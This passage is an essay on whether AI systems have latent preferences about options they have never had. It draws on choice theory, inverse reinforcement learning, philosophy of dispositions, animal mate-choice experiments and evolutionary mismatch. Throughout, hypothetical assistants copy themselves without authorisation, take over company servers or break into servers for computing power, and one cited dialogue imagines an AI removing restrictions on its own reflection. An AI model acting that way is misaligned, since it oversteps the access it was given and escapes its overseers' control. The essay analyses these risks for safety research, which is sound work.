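### When a new option changes the choice between old ones

So far, we have assumed that adding an option doesn't change how the agent ranks the old ones. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that sensible people often violate this assumption. A guest offered a fruit basket with one apple left may take nothing out of politeness, but take an apple if there are two. In another example, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have gone home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option reveals something about the acquaintance.

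Gaining a new option could change an AI system's preferences among the options it already had. A system that gains control of a company's servers, for example, might conclude that its employers trust it, or that somebody is testing it, and treat its ordinary tasks differently as a result. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a mild effect of this kind when language models chose between investments. Adding a plainly worse third asset could change how strongly the models preferred one of the other two.

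Menu effects greatly increase the number of possibilities. If the agent has a stable ranking of A, B and C, D can fit into it in four places. If the agent's choice from each new set of options can be anything, there are two possible choices in each of the three pairs that include D, three in each of the three sets of three, and four in the full set. That makes 2³ × 3³ × 4 = 864 patterns. We could restore a stable ranking by describing the options more fully, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options. But then an old action can become a new option whenever the menu changes, and the observer has no record of choices about it.

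### Options that go unnoticed

An agent may also be choosing from fewer options than the observer thinks, like the assistant that never opened the file with the server password. *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Application to Short-Term Travel Decisions* describes one way to handle this for travellers, which is to estimate the probability that a traveller is choosing from each possible set of options, then average the predictions for those sets, weighted by those probabilities.

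The strength of a clean record as evidence can depend heavily on how likely the assistant was to notice the option. Suppose that the assistant could have read that file at any time during a thousand tasks, and that a version of Collector that would take the servers as soon as it saw the password has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the file during each task. Its chance of finishing all the tasks without taking the servers is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. Worker is certain to have a clean record, so the record favours Worker by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.7:1. If the chance of opening the file were 1 in 100 per task, the ratio would be more than 20,000:1. A supervisor who doesn't know how often the assistant looks in such files cannot tell how strongly the record favours Worker.

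Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay show that choices can sometimes reveal what a person noticed. They assume that removing an overlooked option doesn't change what else the person notices. Suppose someone picks X from a set that includes Y, but picks something else when Y is gone. Removing Y changed the choice, so the person must have noticed Y and preferred X to it. But a fully attentive agent with a stable ranking wouldn't change its choice if a rejected option were removed, so the method would reveal nothing about that agent. If a supervisor deletes the password file and the assistant carries on as before, we can't tell whether it saw the password and declined to use it or never saw it.

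### Inferring an AI system's rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out a reward function from an agent's behaviour, has the same problem. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then as good as every other, as with the shopper who gives every basket the same score. They proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. The behaviour itself gives no reason to think that a reward chosen this way is the right one.

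*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit one type of data equally well, even when the data is unlimited. Which functions remain possible depends on the type of data, such as expert behavior or comparisons between courses of action. Some of the remaining differences are harmless because they don't affect the reward's intended use.

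Reward functions that differ only over places the agent could never reach may still lead to harm later. If a robot has always worked in a building where one room was locked, a reward function can assign any value to being in that room without changing what the robot should have done. We therefore can't predict from its past behaviour what it will do if somebody unlocks the door.

Observing the same agent in different environments can narrow the possibilities considerably. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), an observer who can put the agent in any environment needs only a small number of well-chosen ones to remove this kind of ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves that two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by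 a constant, which has no practical effect. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) reaches a similar result for agents whose choices are somewhat random in a particular mathematical way. An observer can recover such an agent's rewards up to a constant by watching it either in sufficiently different environments or in one environment with two different degrees of patience about future rewards.

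Developers cannot use every environment, however, because some would give the system the access they are worried about. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that chooses which environment from a fixed list to watch an expert in next, and must then act on the expert's behalf in a new one. The paper's limit on how far the learner will fall short of the expert has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second depends on how much the new environment involves parts of the reward that none of the listed environments could reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it. It is zero when every relevant part of the reward has already affected behaviour in at least one listed environment.

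The researchers showed each learner 100 demonstrations in small artificial worlds, then tested it in 1,000 new ones. When the available worlds differed from one another to a similar degree, a learner that watched the expert in only one world had a worst-case loss about six times that of a learner that chose among ten. When some worlds were much more distinctive than others, the loss was only about twice as large, because the learner with ten worlds also did considerably worse.

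In another experiment, the expert moved through mazes with rewards at three goals, and the learner often chose to watch it in mazes where walls blocked all three. The expert wandered at random there, which showed that it valued all the squares it could reach equally. An environment without attractive options can thus be informative, but in those mazes the learner discovered only the value of the open squares. To find out how much the expert valued a goal, the learner had to watch it in a maze where that goal was reachable.

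All these methods assume that the observer knows roughly how the agent turns its rewards into actions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, the process that selects actions given the reward. The same behaviour could come from an agent that pursues its reward perfectly, one that has the opposite reward and always does the worst it can by that reward, or one whose planner ignores rewards and carries out fixed responses. Observing the agent in every possible environment would not show which explanation is correct. Preferring simple explanations doesn't either, because some of the strange combinations of reward and planner are always about as simple as the simplest one that fits the behaviour.

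The perfect agent and its perverse opposite would do the same thing with any new option, so a supervisor who wants only to predict the system's behaviour need not tell them apart. In more ordinary cases, mistaking poor planning for a lack of desire does matter for prediction. An assistant that never acquires extra computing time may not want any, or it may want a great deal and be bad at getting it. Its behaviour could be the same in both cases until further training makes it a better planner. An agent that carries out fixed responses may have no ranking of new options to discover.

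## Whether a system has preferences about things it has never represented

An agent has a latent preference only if something about the agent already determines, at least roughly, how it would choose. It is easy to accept that this condition is met for options the agent understands but has never had, such as spending a hundred million pounds, but harder to accept for options it has no concept of.

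Suppose an AI assistant answers a company's email. It has 800 messages waiting and can answer 500 of them today. It has no idea that a program can start a second copy of itself, and it could not have worked this out. Then it reads a software manual that explains how, and it already has the permissions it needs. With a copy to share the work, all 800 messages would get an answer. Did the assistant prefer copying itself to working alone before it opened the manual? (The case is artificial, because real language models read a great deal about software in pre-training. But a new technology could bring options that no training text describes.)

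There are three possible answers. The assistant may have had a stored but unexpressed ranking that included copying. It may have had only a general procedure for judging plans, which produced a ranking once it understood what copying was. Or it may have constructed the preference while choosing, in which case a differently worded manual could have led to a different preference.

### A stored ranking

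Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes this as the idea that people read their preferences off a "master list". If the assistant had such a list, it would have included copying even before the assistant had represented that option.

People may have settled tastes that they discover only by trying things. *Preference Discovery* examines this idea, and in an online experiment people did learn their tastes this way, though with more error than the theory predicted. A person's tongue and brain may determine whether she will enjoy a fruit before she tries it. It is less clear what could determine the assistant's attitude to copying, since nothing in the assistant represents copying.

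The assistant may rank outcomes by something broader, such as the number of messages answered. Copying would then rank above working alone, but the assistant would have a rule for scoring outcomes rather than a ranked list of them. Similarly, someone who knows long multiplication has probably never memorised 347 × 28, but the method determines that the answer is 9,716.

### When learning about an option creates the preference

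*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) shows how a test for a disposition can mislead. This matters if a preference is a disposition, because a simple test for a preference about copying then seems to be to explain copying to the assistant, give it the opportunity, and see what it does. Lewis credits the philosopher C. B. Martin with the example of a dead wire attached to a machine that makes the wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. Touching the wire would produce a current, even though the wire is dead until then. In Lewis's reverse example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it, so the glass is fragile now but would not break if struck.

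Teaching the assistant about copying itself could create a preference or remove one. If engineers retrain it on a thousand stories about heroic programs that copy themselves, and it then copies itself at the first opportunity, the stories may have given it the preference along with the concept. Retraining it on warnings about copying could remove an inclination it already had.

Lewis's solution is to look for a "causal basis", a property the thing already has that, if retained, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. For the assistant, this might be a tendency to pick whichever plan gets the most messages answered. Reading a plain manual during its work doesn't change the strengths of the connections inside the model, so if the assistant then copies itself to get more messages answered, the tendency was probably there before. Retraining does change the connections and could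 have created the tendency. The company has an unwanted copy in both cases, but if retraining created the tendency, an inspector who examined the original model would have found nothing wrong.

Other philosophers put less weight on what is inside the agent. Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to assign beliefs and desires together, so that the agent comes out broadly reasonable. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" treats a system as having whatever beliefs and goals best predict its behaviour. On either approach, "it wants the messages answered" and "it wants to answer messages within its job" could be equally good interpretations of everything the assistant did before it read the manual. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) distinguishes the goals an AI uses internally to evaluate plans from those an observer would infer from its behaviour. The two can differ. For example,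 a company might justify every decision by its humanitarian mission but usually pick the most profitable option that the mission does not plainly forbid.

### A general procedure

Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift argue in *The Synthesis of Preference* that consumers bring lasting dispositions to products they have never seen. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already like sweet things, and so prefer chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both. People who had never come across the Nintendo Wii's motion-sensitive remote may already have wanted games that felt lifelike. They accept that it is hard to test whether a particular choice came from such a disposition or from the circumstances.

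An AI system's procedure might be fairly simple. If the assistant scores each plan by the number of messages answered, copying itself scores 800 and working alone scores 500, so it copies itself. A more cautious assistant might first check whether anyone has authorised the plan, find that no one has, and carry on alone. Neither had any attitude to copying as such before it read the manual, but someone who knew their procedures could have predicted both choices.

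A procedure can also fail to give an answer. Perhaps the assistant aimed to answer as many messages as possible itself, but had never needed to settle whether "itself" would include a copy. Copying scores 800 if it does and at most 500 if it doesn't, with a lower score if the copy takes some messages the assistant would have answered.

In that case the assistant's preferences may be incomplete, meaning that it neither prefers one plan nor is indifferent between them. A small improvement to one option is enough to end indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two £10 notes will take whichever comes with an extra penny, but an extra £50 a year is unlikely to decide the matter for someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested that people may rank options only partially because they have many goals with no common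 measure.

More rankings fit an agent's record if its preferences can be incomplete. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C. A new option D can take four places in that order if it must be ranked against all three. If D can be unranked against any of them, there are ten possibilities, because the number of options ranked above or below D can total anything from zero to three. For example, D might be below A but unranked against B and C. The agent will then never pick D while A is available. If A is missing, its preferences do not settle whether it picks D, and the choice depends on something else, such as the order in which the options appear.

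### Options that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people face a similar gap in some of the most important decisions of their lives. *Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) also describes a minor case, a choice at breakfast between pineapple and durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. Someone who has never tasted durian cannot assign a value to its taste, and so "can't, in a sense, have a preference" between the two tastes, but could still order durian out of curiosity.

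Having a first child is harder, because it may also change what the parent cares about. Paul imagines someone who is happy without children but learns that people like her almost always come to value parenthood highly after having a child. She now prefers to stay childless, but would prefer having the child once she became a parent.

*Expecting the Unexpected* replies that new experiences often resemble familiar ones, and that this resemblance can be enough to estimate how much we would like the new ones. For instance, someone who dislikes every strong cheese has some evidence about whether they would like durian.

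Paul's argument is about what an experience is like, so it has little force for an assistant that judges plans by the number of messages answered, which it can estimate from the manual. The point that parenthood can change what a person wants applies better. If working alongside a copy changed the assistant's goals, its old procedure would predict whether it made the first copy, but might not predict what the two of them did next.

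### Constructed preferences

Slovic repeats a comparison between people's preferences and the decisions of a baseball umpire who says of his calls, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The best-known evidence for this view comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets, such as these:

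| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73 per cent) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness cannot explain this pattern, because the opposite reversal was rare. The students had also mostly reported clear preferences when they chose.

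Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it too little to allow for the risk. When they compare two bets, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds. The researchers found the same pattern in a smaller experiment with 14 students who played for real money, and later among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

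Inconsistency of this kind can make a person lose points repeatedly. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but finally priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and then buy the safe bet back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and own neither bet, and the experimenter could repeat the process.

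The way people are asked to state a preference can affect their answer more than the options do. Slovic describes a study of two road safety programmes in which 67 per cent of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Similarly, the assistant might choose to copy itself when a user asks it to pick between two plans, but give an unrealistically high number when asked how many extra messages would justify a copy.

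Constructed preferences can be predictable and lasting. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the direction of the reversals before they ran the experiment, and *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) argues that people can construct stable preferences. Economists eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Training might similarly make an AI system's choices among familiar options more consistent. But a system has had no such practice with an option it has just discovered, so construction seems most likely where the safety argument applies.

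### Goals that depend on context

Some writers expect even very capable AI agents to have goals that vary with context. Kokotajlo gives the example of a company that maximises profit but would switch to relief work if a disaster struck nearby. The company gives nothing to distant disasters and does not prepare for a local one, so it is not balancing the two goals. He and two colleagues each guessed an 80 or 90 per cent chance that this kind of switching would feature prominently in the goals of an advanced AI they imagined for 2027.

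He also suggests that an AI's goals may be consistent only in situations like those in its training. In other situations, how it extends them might depend on accidents, much as a philosophy student's verdict on a strange thought experiment may depend on a film they saw the night before. The AI could still be highly competent at carrying out whatever it decided.

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue, applies this disagreement to an AI that can complete a six-month research project. The AI needs more computing power and knows enough to get it by breaking into a server. One participant, Matt, thinks it might never consider doing so, because it learned to do research by combining the methods of human researchers, which did not include breaking into servers. A model may also fail to recall in one context what it knows in another. For example, a language model may be able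 to name Tom Cruise's mother but not to name her son when given her name. Similarly, an assistant could know all about copying but not think of it when 800 messages are waiting.

The other participant replies that research constantly requires an agent to notice what it lacks and look for ways to get it. An AI that has learned to do this in thousands of settings should also do it when it lacks computing power. A truly novel project would include more than ten steps that are further from the AI's training than taking over the server. On this view, the AI doesn't need to have planned the takeover beforehand, because the procedure that looks for such plans is always running.

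The same participant claims that goals which depend on context are unstable under reflection. For example, an AI trained to prefer one style of research may notice, after months without success, that it never has certain kinds of idea, and work to remove this restriction. In a reply to the dialogue, another writer suggests that developers could stop an AI from reflecting above a certain level. The participant who made the claim doubts that such an AI could solve hard problems, since these often require rethinking the whole approach. The dialogue breaks off before Matt and the other participant discuss reflection properly, so it contains little argument for the claim of instability.

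Lichtenstein and Slovic found a little evidence about people in a real-money experiment, where they interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences and pressed them to reconsider. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how an experimenter could exploit their inconsistency to take their points. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. Reflection therefore made most of the students more consistent, but an experimenter was pushing them. An AI that notices a conflict between its goals also has to choose which one to keep, and it can't make that choice on consistency alone.

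### What the safety argument needs

The argument's first premise was that whatever guides a system's choices also ranks outcomes that aren't among its current options. A stored ranking would make this literally true, but a general procedure for judging outcomes is enough. If the assistant's way of judging plans would favour copying itself as soon as it understood the idea, its good behaviour before then depended on its ignorance, even if it had no secret wish to copy itself.

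If the assistant constructs its preference on the spot, the premise is false as stated, but the assistant may still copy itself. A formula that Kivetz and colleagues take from earlier work by Tversky and Simonson combines lasting and constructed preferences:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S).

Here v(x) is the value option x has in every context, g(x, S) is the value added or removed by the set of options S, and θ is the weight on g. S can also stand for the whole situation, including the wording of the request. Suppose v is 2 points lower for copying than for working alone, and the difference in g between the two is equally likely to be anywhere from −5 to +5 points. If θ is 0.2, context can add at most 1 point, so the assistant never copies itself. If θ is 1, it copies itself whenever context adds more than 2 points, which happens in 30 per cent of situations.

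The more an assistant's choices depend on context, the less one good choice helps predict the next. If an assistant copied itself in only 1 per cent of situations, independently of what it did in the others, it would have a more than 99.99 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 situations. A test of ten situations would include a case of copying less than 10 per cent of the time.

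## Animal experiments on preferences for traits the species never had

The most direct way to test whether an agent has a latent preference is to give it the missing option and see what it does. Biologists have done this many times with mate choice. They add an ornament to some males of a species whose males lack it, then measure whether females prefer the ornamented males. If so, the females were probably already disposed to prefer them, although they had never met such a male.

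### Why animals might have such preferences

Under the sensory-bias hypothesis, females respond to some male signals because their senses were already suited to them. Such a bias may have evolved because it was useful for something else, such as finding food, or it may be a side effect of the animal's physiology (Frame and Servedio, *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias*, 2012). Guppies, for example, often eat orange fruit. Helen Rodd and her colleagues suggested that this taste for orange carries over into the females' choice of mates, according to the biologist Michael Ryan in *The Mate Selection Trapdoor* (Nautilus, 2017).

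Side effects can also arise in artificial systems. Basolo (1996), in *The Phylogenetic Distribution of a Female Preference*, cites 1993 simulations of a simple neural network that recognised visual patterns. In some cases, the network responded more strongly to patterns it had never encountered than to those it had evolved to recognise.

The hypothesis also claims that the preference existed before the ornament. Basolo sets three conditions for showing this. Females must prefer the ornament in a species that has it, the group's ancestors must have lacked it, and females must also prefer it in a species that has kept the ancestral, unornamented form. Showing a latent preference in living animals requires only that females prefer an ornament their own males lack. The other conditions help to show whether the preference influenced the ornament's evolution.

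### Swords on fish without swords

Male green swordtails have a "sword", a long, coloured extension of the lower tail fin, and females prefer males with longer swords. Males of the closely related platyfish have no sword. Basolo surgically attached artificial swords to male platyfish. Because the surgery and the attachment might affect how a male swam or courted, she gave each rival male a transparent attachment of the same length. In each of two platyfish species, all six females she tested preferred the male with the visible sword. If females chose at random, all six would choose the same type of male about 3 per cent of the time.

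Platyfish, however, may once have had swords. The family tree in *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies* (2013) puts the origin of the sword in the common ancestor of both groups, which would mean that platyfish later lost it. The females' preference could then be left over from when males had swords. An earlier tree had raised the same difficulty, so Basolo also tested *Priapella olmecae*, a fish from a neighbouring group in which no species has a sword. Of 14 females, 13 preferred males with artificial swords. In another test, with 12 females, females spent more time in courtship when the male's artificial sword was longer (correlation 0.9).

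Basolo and Delaney (2001), in *Male biases for male characteristics in females in Priapella olmecae and Xiphophorus helleri*, found that male *Priapella* had the preference too. These males preferred females with swords, whereas male green swordtails avoided such females.

### A taste for swords or a taste for size

Female swordtails may prefer swords because a sword makes a male look longer, and females of many species prefer large males. *Female preference for swords in Xiphophorus helleri reflects a bias for large apparent size* (Rosenthal, 1998) tested this explanation by showing female green swordtails altered videos of a courting male. They strongly preferred the intact male to the same male with parts of his sword deleted. But when Rosenthal enlarged the swordless male to make up for the lost length, the preference disappeared. The females found a moving sword with no male attached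 no more attractive than a blank background.

In *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, Ord (2026) argues that the bias originated in a general preference for larger mates. On this account, the sword is a "cheat" that makes a male look bigger without growing a bigger body. Other fish have evolved different versions of the cheat, such as the enlarged fin on the backs of male sailfin mollies and the large gonopodium of male mosquitofish, a modified fin used to inseminate females. Ord also cites an experiment in which female mollies of two species preferred videos of males of their own species with a sword added.

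If Ord is right, someone who had never seen a sword could have used the same reasoning as the BART forecast to predict how females would respond to one. Females had always chosen among males of different sizes, so their choices would show how much they valued size, and a sword adds size in a new way.

The size explanation works worst for *Priapella*, the species that most clearly never had swords. *Evolutionary change in a receiver bias* (Basolo, 1998) compared how strongly females responded to body size and to sword length. Green swordtails, which already have swords, responded about equally to both, so the explanation works best for them. *Priapella* females responded to swords even more strongly than green swordtails did, but showed no preference for larger bodies. An observer who had measured only their response to size would have expected them to ignore swords.

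Females favour the sword's three coloured stripes as well as its size, according to Trainor and Basolo (2006) in *Location, location, location*. The stripes may help females judge size, so this preference does not necessarily count against the size explanation. Caves and Kelley (2025), in *The perceptual effects of signal components*, found that the sword's black margins are crucial to how female green swordtails tell signals of different sizes apart.

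### Crests, egg-spots and white dots

None of the roughly 120 species of grassfinch has a crest. In *A Taste for the Beautiful*, Burley and Symanski (1998) put artificial crests on birds of two Australian species and found that birds of the opposite sex preferred those with white crests. A general liking for novelty would not explain this. The birds did not prefer the other crest colours tested, which were just as unfamiliar, and their preference for white had not faded after 12 weeks, the longest period in the study.

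Birds can also learn to like crests. Burley (2006), in *An Eye for Detail*, raised zebra finches in colonies where the adults wore white crests with either a vertical or a horizontal black stripe. The young birds later preferred mates with the type of crest they had grown up around. Anyone testing for a latent preference therefore has to know what the animal has experienced, since its upbringing may have created the preference.

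Males of about 1,500 species of African cichlid fish court females by displaying egg-spots, which are yellow, orange or red marks on the anal fin that resemble fish eggs. In *A Sensory Bias Has Triggered the Evolution of Egg-Spots in Cichlid Fishes*, Egger, Klaefiger and colleagues (2011) tested 20 females of a species that probably never had them. Each female saw two moving images of the same male on a screen, one with an added egg-spot covering less than 1 per cent of his side. The females spent more time near the image with the spot and followed its movements more often. Removing the red fringe that these males naturally have on the same fin had no effect on 15 females, so they weren't responding to just any difference between the images.

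The team also showed coloured dots to a range of cichlid species outside any mating context. Most species, including some without egg-spots, pecked mainly at yellow, orange or red dots, though three had no clear preference for these colours. Males generally shared the preference, so the researchers suspect that it evolved because it helped the fish find nutritious food, such as shrimps and eggs. If so, a biologist could have predicted how females would respond to egg-spots by watching what they pecked at.

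Mizuno and Soma (2023), in *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, looked for a similar connection in 95 birds from 12 species of the family that includes grassfinches. About a quarter of the species in the family have white dots on their feathers. The researchers placed each bird between printed patterns of white dots and white stripes and counted how often it gazed at each. Hungry birds directed an estimated 61.5 per cent of their gazes at the dots. When the birds had food, the figure was 56.1 per cent, which could easily be chance. The results did not differ significantly between species with dots and species without them.

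This evidence is weaker than that from the fish experiments. A bird may look at a pattern without wanting a mate that has it, and these birds had eaten round seeds all their lives, so they may have learned to look for dots.

### Hidden peaks and wide tolerance

An animal that accepts a new trait may not prefer it to the old ones. In *Latent preference for red ornamentation drives interspecific mating in nascent jumping spider species*, Yan, Huh and colleagues (2025) distinguish latent preferences from permissive ones. Both are peaks in the preference function, which gives the strength of an animal's response to each value of a trait. A permissive preference is a wide peak that extends beyond the trait's existing range. A latent preference is a separate peak at values that no male of the species has.

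Suppose the calls of local male frogs range from 4 to 5 kilohertz. Females with a permissive preference might respond equally to any call from 3 to 6 kilohertz. Females with a latent preference might respond weakly to a 6-kilohertz call but more strongly to an 8-kilohertz call than to any local one. If a male with an 8-kilohertz call arrived, only the females with the latent preference would choose him over the local males. Similarly, an AI system could be willing to use a new tool without preferring it to its existing methods.

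Yan and colleagues studied two closely related species of jumping spider from separate parts of the western United States. Males of *Habronattus americanus* have red on their faces and front legs, while the *Habronattus sansoni* males in the study were brown and black. When the researchers paired *sansoni* females with males of their own species, 11 of 35 pairs mated, compared with 23 of 31 pairs when the males were *americanus*.

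The two kinds of male also court differently, so the team painted males of each species with red or brown eyeliner and paired them with females of their own species.

| Species | Mated when painted brown | Mated when painted red |
|---|---|---|
| *H. sansoni* (naturally brown) | 11% | 45% |
| *H. americanus* (naturally red) | 48% | 54% |

Red paint made *sansoni* males much more successful, which mere tolerance of red would not explain. But only 38 *sansoni* males took part, and just two of those painted brown mated. The researchers classify the preference as latent because red is so different from the males' natural colours. Two colours are not enough to trace the shape of a preference function, however. The females' response might have a separate peak at red or keep rising with brightness or contrast, much as the response of *Priapella* females rose with sword length. The experiment also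 cannot separate a bias towards red from a liking for novelty.

The latent preference seems to have outweighed one that was already visible. Among their own males, *sansoni* females favoured those that spent longer displaying with leg movements and vibrations. Successful *sansoni* males displayed for about 33 seconds on average, and successful *americanus* males for only about 7, yet *sansoni* females mated much more often with the red *americanus* males. A prediction based only on how these females chose among their own males would have been wrong.

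### When the expected preference was missing

Paint had no significant effect on *americanus*, the naturally red species. The team suggests that a preference for red may weaken once most males are red, but the red eyeliner may also have covered a natural shade the females liked better.

Tests with swords have also given results that a close relative's preference would not predict. Basolo (2002) found in *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish* that females of *Heterandria bimaculata*, a swordless species in the same family as the swordtails, preferred males without swords. Rosenthal (2006) reports the same preference in *Female disdain for swords in a swordtail fish*, for a swordtail species that had lost its sword. Makowicz, Tanner and colleagues (2016) found in *Pre-existing biases for swords in mollies (Poecilia)* that the response to swords in the Amazon molly,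 a hybrid fish, varied between populations. A close relative's preference is therefore an unreliable guide, and a species may even have the opposite preference.

Some published effects may not be real. Researchers have long reported that the colour of zebra finches' identification leg bands affects how attractive the birds are. One study reported that the bands also changed how much males courted and how much they weighed, but *No Band Color Effects on Male Courtship Rate or Body Mass* (Seguin and Forstmeier, 2012) describes four experiments that failed to reproduce either effect. Those results leave open whether females prefer certain bands. *Colour Cues That Are Not Directly Attached to the Body of Males* describes four tests of whether coloured objects near a male zebra finch influence females. Only the first test found an effect, which the researcher concluded was probably a false positive.

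### Exaggerated signals and evolutionary traps

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of a natural signal that produces a stronger response than the natural one. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that chicks pecked about a quarter more often at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Exaggeration doesn't always strengthen the response, though. *Secondary reduction of preference for the sword ornament in the pygmy swordtail* (Rosenthal, 2002) reports that female pygmy swordtails were biased against animated males with exaggerated swords.

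In an evolutionary trap, a change in the environment turns a useful response into a harmful one. Some male jewel beetles in Western Australia try to mate with discarded beer bottles, which are brown, shiny and dimpled, like a very large female. When the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz put four bottles on the ground, two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and each stayed until the researchers removed it. Recognising females by these features had worked well when only females had them, much like the smiles in Arbital's fable.

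A new option can exploit a bias without harming the chooser. Ryan argues in Nautilus that hidden preferences usually benefit the chooser once a male trait reveals them, because females find conspicuous males faster and so spend less time exposed to predators while searching.

### How common hidden preferences are

Ryan believes that animals have a great many hidden preferences. He describes 29 experiments in which James Gould and his colleagues showed female mosquitofish models of males with swords, shark-like fins, speckles and other alterations. The females preferred the altered models in almost every comparison. Ryan and his colleagues ran 31 similar experiments on túngara frogs, whose males attract females by adding a "chuck" to their call. Females also liked many of the sounds the researchers put in its place, including white noise and bells.

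These experiments show that two species have many hidden preferences, but not what proportion of all possible new traits would appeal to them. The researchers chose which traits to try, and there is no complete list from which to draw a fair sample. Examples from nature are an even more biased sample. Ryan and Molly Cummings reviewed hundreds of cases in which males evolved traits that exploit hidden preferences, but a trait that repelled females would have been unlikely to spread, so such a review would rarely include one.

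All of these experiments also made the new option easy to take. Basolo put a male with a sword in the tank, so a female platyfish did not have to imagine a sword, look for a male that had one, or work out what would follow from choosing him. The results support the claim that an agent's preferences can extend beyond the options it has had, but they are not evidence that an agent will look for new options or plan how to get them, which an AI system might have to do before it could take over a company's servers.

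## Human behaviour with modern options, and the analogy with AI training

The female platyfish in Basolo's experiments chose a sword that somebody else had attached, but people invent new options for themselves, and some of these satisfy a desire without bringing the benefit that caused it to evolve. Biologists call this evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that helped an animal's ancestors survive and reproduce stops helping because conditions have changed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use human examples of mismatch to argue that an AI system that behaves well in training will pursue something else once it can.

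### Old desires and new options

Sweet taste is the simplest example. The two genes that let people taste sweetness are hundreds of millions of years old, and most vertebrates share them, according to the anthropology magazine Sapiens. Natural selection tends to preserve useful genes and let others decay, so the ability has probably been useful for most of that time. It leads animals to energy-rich foods such as ripe fruit. Sucralose, a sweetener about 600 times as sweet as sugar, provides almost no energy, and people buy it for that reason.

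Soares argues in the podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Clearer Thinking, 2025) that liking sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily. Someone watching early humans might have been puzzled by how much they liked honeycomb, but would have seen little else to worry about until people could manufacture biscuits and crisps. By 2022, about one in eight people worldwide were living with obesity.

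Sex used to lead to children fairly reliably, but contraception has weakened the connection. In the 1960s, women worldwide had about five children on average, compared with a little over two today. South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, about a third of what a population needs to replace itself.

A man who cared above all about passing on his genes would be eager to donate sperm. The online essay *Ethical sperm donation* quotes a report that the average donor at Cryos, a Danish sperm bank, could assume he had fathered 25 children. Another donor kept track of 70 children, and his total later seems to have passed 200. Yet, as Soares points out, people don't compete for places at sperm banks as they do for places at universities. But the number of donors is a poor measure of men's reluctance, because banks have strict medical standards and only a small share of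 applicants end up donating.

As a starker test, Soares asks in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* whether you would like someone to kill you now and replace you with an entity that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who valued only genetic fitness (roughly, success in leaving copies of one's genes) would be delighted to accept.

### What people wanted all along

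Only some of these examples involve latent preferences. Newborn babies like sweet things, so an adult who enjoys sucralose on first tasting it probably has a disposition that people had long before sucralose existed. Liking ice cream depends more on learning, which can change how people react to a food. Many Germans enjoy raw minced pork on a roll, but it disgusts people who have learned to think of raw pork as dangerous. Early humans had the inborn tastes from which a liking for ice cream could develop, but it would be an exaggeration to say that they already preferred ice cream to strawberries.

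Family size is harder to interpret. Birth rates began to fall in France in the late eighteenth century and in most of western Europe before the First World War, long before the contraceptive pill. Couples relied heavily on withdrawal and abstinence, which had always been possible, but their circumstances had changed. More of their children survived, and schooling made each child more expensive. An observer who saw only that births fell as modern contraception spread might attribute the whole decline to the new options, although part of it happened without them.

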